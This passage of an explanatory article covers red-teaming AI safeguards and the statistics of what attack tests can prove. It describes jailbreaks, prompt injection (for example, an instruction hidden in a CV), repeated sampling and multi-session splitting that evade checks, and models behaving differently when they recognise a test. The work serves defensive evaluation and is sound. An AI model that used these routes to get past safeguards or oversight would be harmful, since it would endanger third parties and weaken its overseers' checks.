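# Red teaming of deployed AI security systems: what adversarial testing can and cannot establish

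## What is tested, and how a red-team exercise works

Red teaming means attacking a system, usually with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from war games. In the Kriegsspiel that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours when they simulated the Soviet Union during the Cold War. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice into computer security, where the US National Security Agency pioneered it in the 1980s. It later spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where few people without a military or security background had heard of it before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

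Red teams test AI security systems, most often the measures a developer puts around an AI model to stop people misusing or hijacking it. The term also covers AI tools that detect threats such as malicious software or fraudulent card payments, which red teams attack by trying to get something bad past the detector. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers have published far more tests of them. That evidence does not transfer neatly to other systems. A fraud detector gives a yes or no answer on each payment, and the bank often learns later whether the payment was fraudulent, whereas someone has to judge whether a chatbot's open-ended text is harmful.

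### Safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep people from misusing or hijacking an AI system. One safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. Another is a detector, a classifier that runs alongside the model and labels an input or output as malicious or benign. Vendors sell one or more detectors as a "guardrail". Some detectors check the user's message, while others, which developers tend to call output filters, check the model's answer. Others ignore the text and measure the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply. The company can also restrict or ban an account.

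None of these safeguards is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, lists weaknesses for every kind of safeguard it covers. It also describes the usual answer, which is to combine several so that when one fails another may hold. Security engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for an image generator, describes three checks. The chat model can refuse the request, a monitor checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, and the same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

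### One request, followed through

Language models often have more layers of defense. Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for help with a laboratory procedure that OpenAI restricts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's own training as the first obstacle and reports that the model alone scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses on the company's test set of severe biology requests.

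If the model does answer, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety assigns the reply a threat type and blocks it if that type is high-risk. If the fast classifier misses the topic, the slower model doesn't review the reply, and the user receives it unless another check catches it. The slower model can also fail by assigning the wrong threat type. For some higher-risk uses, the system also checks activations. If they suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply partway through while a second check confirms or dismisses the warning.

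The last safeguard applies to the account, which OpenAI may review, restrict or ban after repeated attempts, though a ban cannot take back an answer already sent. A layer that checks one conversation at a time will have trouble detecting a user who spreads harmless-looking steps over several sessions or accounts, a pattern OpenAI includes in its own list of threats.

Running the smaller check before the larger one saves compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar arrangement at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A detector scores every exchange using the model's activations and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two. Over a month of real traffic starting on December 1, 2025, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.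 The first stage can be oversensitive because the larger classifier rechecks what it flags, but it must not miss attacks, because the larger classifier never receives what it lets through.

Some of those 500 refusals will be mistakes. A false positive is a harmless input that a safeguard blocks, and counting them requires either sorting the refusals or starting from requests known to be harmless. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, used the second method with Astra. In the results OpenAI reports, the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%, so false positives on that test rose from about 1 in 100 to nearly 5 in 100. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the release, had warned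 that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on cyber defence. A safeguard that refused everything would withstand any red-team attack, so a result about attacks means little without the false-positive rate at the same settings.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who types directly into the system. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that the victim can be hard to identify. Getting a chatbot to tell a crude joke does little harm, but getting working help with a weapon threatens people who never used the system. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests.

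The victim of prompt injection is typically the user or the organisation running the model. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve it. The risk is greater with agents, which are models that fetch documents and take actions by themselves. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists hijacked tasks, leaked data and unauthorised actions among the results. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Detectors and special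 training try to add that distinction.

The terminology is unsettled. Some authors, including OpenAI, also use the term direct prompt injection for cases where the user types the overriding instruction and harms the operator by getting the model to drop the operator's rules. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak by whether the user's request is forbidden only in that context or in every context. Revealing a company's pricing method might be allowed in an internal audit but forbidden in a customer chat, whereas help with a biological weapon is forbidden everywhere. An agent that resists jailbreaks can therefore still be vulnerable to direct injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses "prompt injection" only for instructions from outside sources, and its audit of the research literature counted 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712 papers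 and 472 mentions of prompt injection in 192.

### The stages of an exercise

An exercise starts with a threat model, a written statement of who attacks, with what access, budget and goal. In biology, OpenAI's threat model for Astra ranges from a novice seeking a known pathogen to an expert seeking a new one. The threat model determines what counts as failure. OpenAI reasons that the novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about one bad answer getting past one layer. For an assistant that reads email, a single failure may matter more, since one planted instruction could be enough to leak a mailbox. Conventional security teams also agree on rules of engagement with the system's owner before they begin. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones,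 and none of the AI papers reported any such preparatory stage.

Testers also differ in how much access they have. A tester with black-box access sees only the system's verdicts, while one with white-box access also sees its scores or internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has white-box access to that model. Four private companies that attacked Astra had intermediate access, which OpenAI calls grey-box, and could see the verdicts of different stages of the stack on an attempt. Much of OpenAI's own testing also used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. More access makes flaws easier to find, but a flaw found this way is harder to interpret because an outsider without that access might never have found it.

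Testers can run a fixed set of inputs and report an attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed), or they can search freely and change tactics as the defence responds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated version that uses an attacker model, a target and a judge model. For the system described above, Anthropic used human testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find one technique that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.

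A person or program must judge each attempt, and the results depend heavily on the threshold for success. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a marking scheme for each question and grade the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The testers found one such attack, after 30 hours, but none that succeeded on all eight questions, and the paper reports this as finding no universal jailbreak. However, a footnote in the paper defines "universal" as consistent success on a majority of the questions, and six out of eight would seem to qualify.

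Testers also judge how severe an attack is. For Astra, OpenAI asks how wide a range of forbidden requests an attack unlocks, and then how much the attack reduces the model's abilities. The reduction can be large. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack.

The testers then report their findings, with a full record of each attack so that the developer can reproduce it. Outsiders who discover a flaw in ordinary software commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and publish after an agreed time for repair. Sinha and colleagues find that this practice is weak in AI.

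Flaws in AI systems are harder to fix reliably than flaws in ordinary software, where a small change to the code is often enough. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes how developers of language models repeat the safety training on the prompts that got through. Developers may instead adjust a detector, but neither repair guarantees that a closely related attack will fail. Sinha and colleagues call such flaws unpatchable. They advise teams to record a family of attacks as one class of weakness and each specific version as a separate vulnerability within it. After a repair, the team runs the old attack again, ideally with variations, and checks that the repair has broken nothing else. Majumdar and colleagues regard an exercise as merely performative if its findings don't lead to verified fixes.

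### Benchmarks, penetration tests and a loose term

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of tasks, so their scores can be compared. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a key advantage. But the distinction has become less clear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) attributes this to automation, because a team that automates its attacks and publishes a success rate is doing something very like benchmarking.

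Penetration testing is closer to red teaming. In a penetration test, authorised experts simulate an attack on a computer system or network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. Red teaming is broader. Security red teams may also test locks and try to fool staff, and Majumdar and colleagues propose that AI red teams ask, before anything is built, whether the problem needs AI at all.

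The term "red teaming" has no agreed scope. Spelda and Stritecky apply it to any testing that can bring out harmful capabilities in a supposedly safe model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as a view of all the harms a system might do, and acknowledges that the discipline "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". A developer's statement that it red-teamed a model therefore tells readers little unless it also gives the threat model, the testers' access to the system, the effort they spent, and who or what judged the results.

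### Three claims

People use these tests to support three claims: that a flaw exists, that flaws are rare or hard to find, and that a repair has closed a known flaw. The work on Astra produced evidence on each. OpenAI's automated searches showed that flaws existed by finding new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing software exploits, and the company put mitigations in place. One part of the automated testing used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The four outside companies found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria, which is evidence that such jailbreaks are rare. When OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds, it found no material regressions. The outside companies' results differed from those of the internal searches, though both tested much the same system. Differences in access, effort or the threshold for severity may explain this.

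The doubts raised in the *International AI Safety Report* apply mostly to claims about how rare flaws are. Bengio and colleagues write that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low, since bugs often evade detection, particularly when a team has limited access or resources. They cite research that questions whether red teaming can give reliable and reproducible results, and they note that outcomes vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Most of these doubts don't apply to a demonstrated flaw, because one reproducible attack, correctly judged, is enough to establish it. After a repair, rerunning the old attack shows whether that attack still works. To check whether the underlying weakness is gone, testers have to think up variations of the attack, and if they find none that work, the conclusion is again a claim about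 rarity and open to the same doubts.

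## Statistical theory: what one successful attack proves and what a clean result proves

One successful attack disproves the claim that no attack works, but no number of failed attacks can prove that claim if the system accepts more inputs than anyone could try. However, people who rely on a safeguard mostly want to know how often it fails. A clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeded, is evidence about the failure rate, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated statistically.

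### What one success establishes

The refutation holds only if the attack really worked. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing, describes a red-team program that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scoring program had matched. The study estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless answers. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. Out of 10,000 attempts, such a judge would flag 90 of the 100 real successes and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless answers, so only about 3% of the reported successes would be real.

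Someone therefore has to read the answer, and the team has to rerun the attack. A language model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Rerunning an attack shows whether it works half the time or once in 500 tries. Both are flaws, but an attacker needs far more tries to exploit the rarer one. Even a verified, reproducible attack doesn't show how many others exist or how long an outsider would take to find one.

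### The highest rate that a clean result allows

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from a large collection, and the system would give a harmful answer to a fraction p of that collection, the harm rate. Each prompt gets a harmless answer with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n do, giving a clean result, with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any harm rate above that value would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call that value a 95% upper bound.

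Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. This affiliation matters little for the formulas, because anyone can check them, but somewhat more for the harm rates Kaur assumes when applying them.

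Unless the sample is very small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits its formal treatment to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

The most familiar formula for error bars, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts, fails when no attack succeeds. Because p is then zero, the error bar has no width and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this "clearly not right". Their simulations show that the formula makes error bars too narrow in small tests generally, and they recommend two standard alternatives, Wilson and Bayesian intervals.

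The bound also depends on the judge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, zero successes in a red-team test means only that the judge recognised none. If the judge misses half of all successful attacks, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.1%.

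### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound gives the highest rate still compatible with the result. It does not give the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. A likelihood ratio measures how far the result should shift that belief. It compares two hypotheses, an unsafe system with harm rate p1 and an acceptable one with a lower rate p0, and divides the chance of a clean result under one by the chance under the other:

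[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. Kaur sets p0 at half of p1 because a 50% reduction in harm is the most commonly claimed improvement in safety reports. The table shows the results for 520 independent prompts and a reader who starts at even odds.

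| Harm rate if unsafe | Chance of a clean result if unsafe | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "unsafe" afterwards | Prompts needed to hold an unsafe model's chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% | 29,956 |

If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1%, a perfect score on AdvBench is strong evidence of safety, since such a model would pass by luck only about once in 200 tests. If the harm rate is 0.1%, an unsafe model would pass more often than not, so the same score on the same number of prompts is only weak evidence.

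How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator should want the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes a clean result on 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a laboratory could feasibly run. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on a test that large would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, laboratories should look for another kind of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

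Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. The comparison uses bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1% for the unsafe model, a clean result provides 0.375 bits of evidence towards "acceptable" and one harmful answer provides 0.625 bits towards "unsafe". At a rate of 1%, a clean result provides 3.78 bits and one harmful answer provides 2.77, but both now favour "acceptable", because an unsafe model should have produced about five harmful answers. One harmful answer still refutes the claim that no attack works. The likelihood ratio is evidence only about which of two systems, both of which sometimes fail, the tester is more likely to be facing.

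### Discrimination and positive controls

A fixed set of prompts provides little evidence about rare flaws because unsafe and acceptable systems both pass almost every item. Skilled attackers may be better at telling them apart, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chance that a whole attack campaign breaks an unsafe system and the chance that it breaks an acceptable one.

A campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones has a 10% chance of failing against an unsafe system and a 90% chance of failing against an acceptable one. One failed campaign therefore lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed test at a harm rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

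A different campaign might break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge counts trivial lapses as successes. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe systems and 15% of acceptable ones, so a failure reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by only a third. Five such campaigns, all unsuccessful, yield 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both examples, so it cannot be used to tell the two campaigns apart. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure them.

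To estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems, testers need to run the same attacks on a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable, and count how often they get in. If they rarely do, their failure against the real target is little evidence that the target is secure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models built for such purposes, for example with a hidden "backdoor" that causes harmful behaviour only on a certain trigger, and compares them to laboratory mice with induced diseases. A team testing safeguards could also use an older version with a known hole, or switch off one layer. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. To weigh the clean result that four outside companies obtained on GPT-6 Astra, a reader would need that figure for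 each company.

A positive control can mislead if its planted flaw is easier to find than a natural one, or if the real target behaves differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of an OpenAI model writing in its reasoning that a task might be a test, and warns that dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed until release. Tests are often easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test and the control model is not, the control overstates the testers' ability. This problem mostly affects safeguards inside the model, such as trained refusal.

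The other rate, how often a campaign breaks acceptable systems, is harder to measure. Measuring it requires systems already known to be acceptable, which is what the testing was meant to establish. Where no estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

### What counts as one trial

Every formula above raises something to the power n, the number of trials, so miscounting the trials can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. The probes all depend on the same starting idea and the same person's skill, so if that person overlooks a weakness, all hundred may miss it. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again and has learned nothing from the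 first. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts an adaptive attack path as one trial with its own fixed budget.

Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the system described in the previous section without finding a technique that worked on all eight questions. These attempts were not independent trials, because the testers were searching for a technique and could learn from each refusal. The number of independent trials is closer to the number of separate searches, which can be far smaller. Counting every attempt as an independent trial would give an upper bound on the success rate of about 1 in 66,000 by the rule of three, which is too low.

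Fixed test sets have a similar problem, because many of their prompts are near-copies of one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had a near-identical partner, and that only about 11% were unique at a looser similarity threshold. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 prompts. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, a clean result on AdvBench amounts to 58 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.0%.

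Real prompts usually fall between perfect copies and independent draws. Survey statisticians account for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the zero-failure formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends models that represent the clustering directly.

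Clusters of this kind are common in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for the grouping. Miller also notes that several answers to one question are not independent draws. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so it lacks the rate per response, which matters most to users.

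The simple bound also assumes that the testers fixed n in advance. In practice a team often finds a flaw, repairs it, tests again and stops when the results look good enough, which gives it many chances to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure not yet seen, and this bound stays valid whenever the team stops.

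They imagine a gambler who bets that this chance is already below some threshold. The gambler loses money on each new kind of failure and gains a little on each session without one. While the chance is still above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 1 in 20 probability of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Once that happens, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has dropped below the threshold. Li and colleagues tried this on records of coding agents doing ordinary tasks for real users, with no attacks involved. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was under 10%.

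### From tested inputs to other inputs

These bounds apply only to the collection the tester sampled from. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result places no limit on the harm rate in use. For example, a model might give harmful answers only to requests in one obscure format. If that format makes up a millionth of the test collection, the model will almost certainly pass, but it will fail every time if attackers use only that format.

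Testers can often reasonably assume some link between test prompts and real attacks, but they have to argue for it. Kaur compared two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts in the test sets scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The test sets might resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble everyday use. Golchin and Wetter give some reason to doubt this, because they found that the low attack success rates on these sets did not carry over to reworded versions of the same requests.

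Developers can strengthen the link by testing on real traffic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts tracked the actual rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The team traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

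A clean test can provide more information than its count of zero harmful outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to draw a harmful output, including prompts that the model would nearly always refuse. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, then extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer could use the method to detect a risk before any harmful output appears, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt.

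Attackers adapt, and they have no reason to choose inputs at random. At a harm rate of 0.57%, a collection of a million possible prompts could contain more than 5,000 that work, and an attacker needs only one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, if repeated, succeeds at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time and in 400 attempts about 98% of the time. Those figures assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and an attacker who learns from each refusal might do better.

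Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between tested and deployed inputs, but only when the tester knows how much more or less common each input will be after release. Nobody knows this for attackers' inputs, because attackers choose them in response to the defence they meet. Testers can instead search for the worst input. Jones and colleagues caution that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others by searching the wrong inputs. Rarity matters less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can run the same search.

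### Treating the campaign as the trial

Testers can answer the objection that attackers choose their inputs by sampling attackers instead of prompts. Each trial is then a complete campaign in which someone with a stated budget looks for the worst input they can find, and the harm rate is the share of campaigns that succeed. The same formulas apply, and the result now accounts for the attacker's freedom to choose inputs.

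Treating each campaign as one trial makes n very small. If the four companies that tested Astra count as four independent campaigns, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 53%, so their clean result is compatible with a system that half of all such campaigns would break. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 clean campaigns. This is consistent with the 3.17 bits that Kaur assigns to a single campaign, because that figure compares only two possibilities, a system that 90% of campaigns would break and one that 10% would break. A system that half of them would break fits neither description, and it would survive a single campaign half the time.

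Using several teams also doesn't guarantee independent trials. Teams read the same papers and start from the same known techniques, so they may share blind spots. Tests by four companies could then provide less evidence than four independent trials.

Future attack campaigns may also differ from the ones tested. Software testing researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to estimate the risk left after an automated search had found no bugs. *STADS* (2018) derives an upper bound on the chance that an error remains undiscovered, but only for errors within the testing tool's search space. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool. Applied to AI safeguards, that limit excludes better-funded attackers and anyone who uses a technique invented after the test.

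A low success rate per campaign can also be falsely reassuring when a product has many attackers. If 1% of campaigns succeed and 100 attackers try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the method. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm one success could do. For the gravest harms, sampling cannot settle the question because, as Li and colleagues note, no amount of random testing can bound the expected harm from an event that is too rare to detect but could do unlimited damage.

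## Tests with a fixed set of attacks, and what their success rates measure

In a fixed-set test, every system faces the same list of attacks, and the testers don't change tactics when an attack fails. These tests are inexpensive to run, so a developer can repeat one after every update. The result is usually a single number, the attack success rate. Researchers use it to argue that one system is safer than another, that a fix has worked, or that a new attack works better than older ones. Any of these conclusions can be wrong even if the testers counted honestly and used a large sample.

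### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, compares attack success rates with survival rates in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors read these figures as estimates of how other patients would fare. The comparison would be worthless if the trial had followed one group for three years and the other for two. Likewise, if two attacks score 65% and 40%, each score estimates an underlying probability of success, and comparing them makes sense only if both probabilities are defined the same way and the test measures each one accurately.

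The threat model, the goals, the rule for counting attempts, and the judge together define that probability. Changing any of them can change the rate substantially, even if the system stays the same.

In jailbreak tests, the goals are harmful requests before they are disguised. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 such requests, each meant to break the usage policies of the large AI providers. It reported that the undisguised requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The earlier comparison had reported success rates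 above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

They also object to ranking kinds of harm by success rate. Nobody calibrates the requests for difficulty, so a test set may contain easy requests about one harm and hard requests about another. A higher rate for the first harm may then reflect its easier requests rather than a particular weakness in the model.

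Measuring how often models fail without an attack helps readers interpret the attack's success rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then disguised by known attacks. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.) The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. A reader who saw only the 18.65% might attribute failures to the attacks that were common without them.

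The gap between plain and disguised requests varies widely by kind of harm. For violent crime, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% when requests were disguised, while for sexual content they fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The rates for disguised requests are similar, and on their own they would hide the fact that the models had refused nearly all the plain requests about violent crime. The 1.56% baseline is uncertain, though, because it represents only 3 unsafe answers out of 192.

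The rates also depend on how Maple and colleagues chose the requests. They started with about 12,000 and kept only those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. They favoured those that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. This is a sensible way to find requests on which an attack could make a difference, but they are not a random sample of each harm, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, so 11.08% doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves in use.

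Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the disguise and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised request, or the judge may have failed to understand the answer. The results do not show which explanation is right, and if a model failed to understand the request, it got a good safety score for being confused. The benchmark's previous version reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and judging, so the smaller gap in 2026 is not evidence that models have improved.

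The way testers prepare their attacks also affects the results. Maple and colleagues chose the version of each attack that worked best on three development models, then discovered that one of these was also among the eight under test. They warn that this model's gap may be too high. Results can also be too low when a language model writes the attacks and sometimes refuses to. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations between an attacker model and three well-known chatbots. The attacker refused to write an attack on three turns, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini received nothing on those turns, but they still counted toward the ten allotted per conversation, which made it look more resistant. Testers can easily avoid this error by counting only attacks that reached the target. The pilot cannot rank the three chatbots because it ran only five conversations with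 each.

### Counting attempts and counting goals

In most jailbreak studies, the attack success rate is the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow at each goal before counting that goal as a failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues trace the gap between two published success rates to a difference in what the rates measure. A paper had compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported success rates of 31% for an established attack and 89% for its own. The established attack refined its prompt over 500 steps, then drew one answer per goal. The new attack drew 8 answers under each of 49 configurations, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The first rate therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, and the second estimates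 how often at least one of 392 is.

The difference can be very large. As with the repeated attacks in the previous section, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of at least one success over 392 independent attempts, without any improvement in the attack.

They reran the experiment with 49 answers to each request under every configuration to see how much of the 89% came from repetition. The share of single answers judged harmful stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising as the settings became more random.

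Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Both give harmful answers 20% of the time over 100 requests. The first always answers the same 20 requests and always refuses the other 80, so after 50 tries at each request, its rate by goal is still 20%. The second has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try, so after 50 tries it will have answered practically all of them. Making a model's output more random moves it towards the second pattern.

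Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from the earlier comparison and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unaltered, at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In the earlier comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model with roughly the same number of attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that anyone who presents a new attack should at least show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

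Each way of counting suits a different kind of attacker. A person at a keyboard can ask 392 times, unless the provider bans the account first, so the rate by goal is the relevant one. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may get only one chance with each agent that reads it, which makes the single-attempt rate more informative. Readers often cannot tell which rate they are looking at. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the published code frequently left out the calculation.

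### How the judge changes the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts, which has nothing to do with the harmless inputs that a safeguard blocks. If a is the true success rate, then on average

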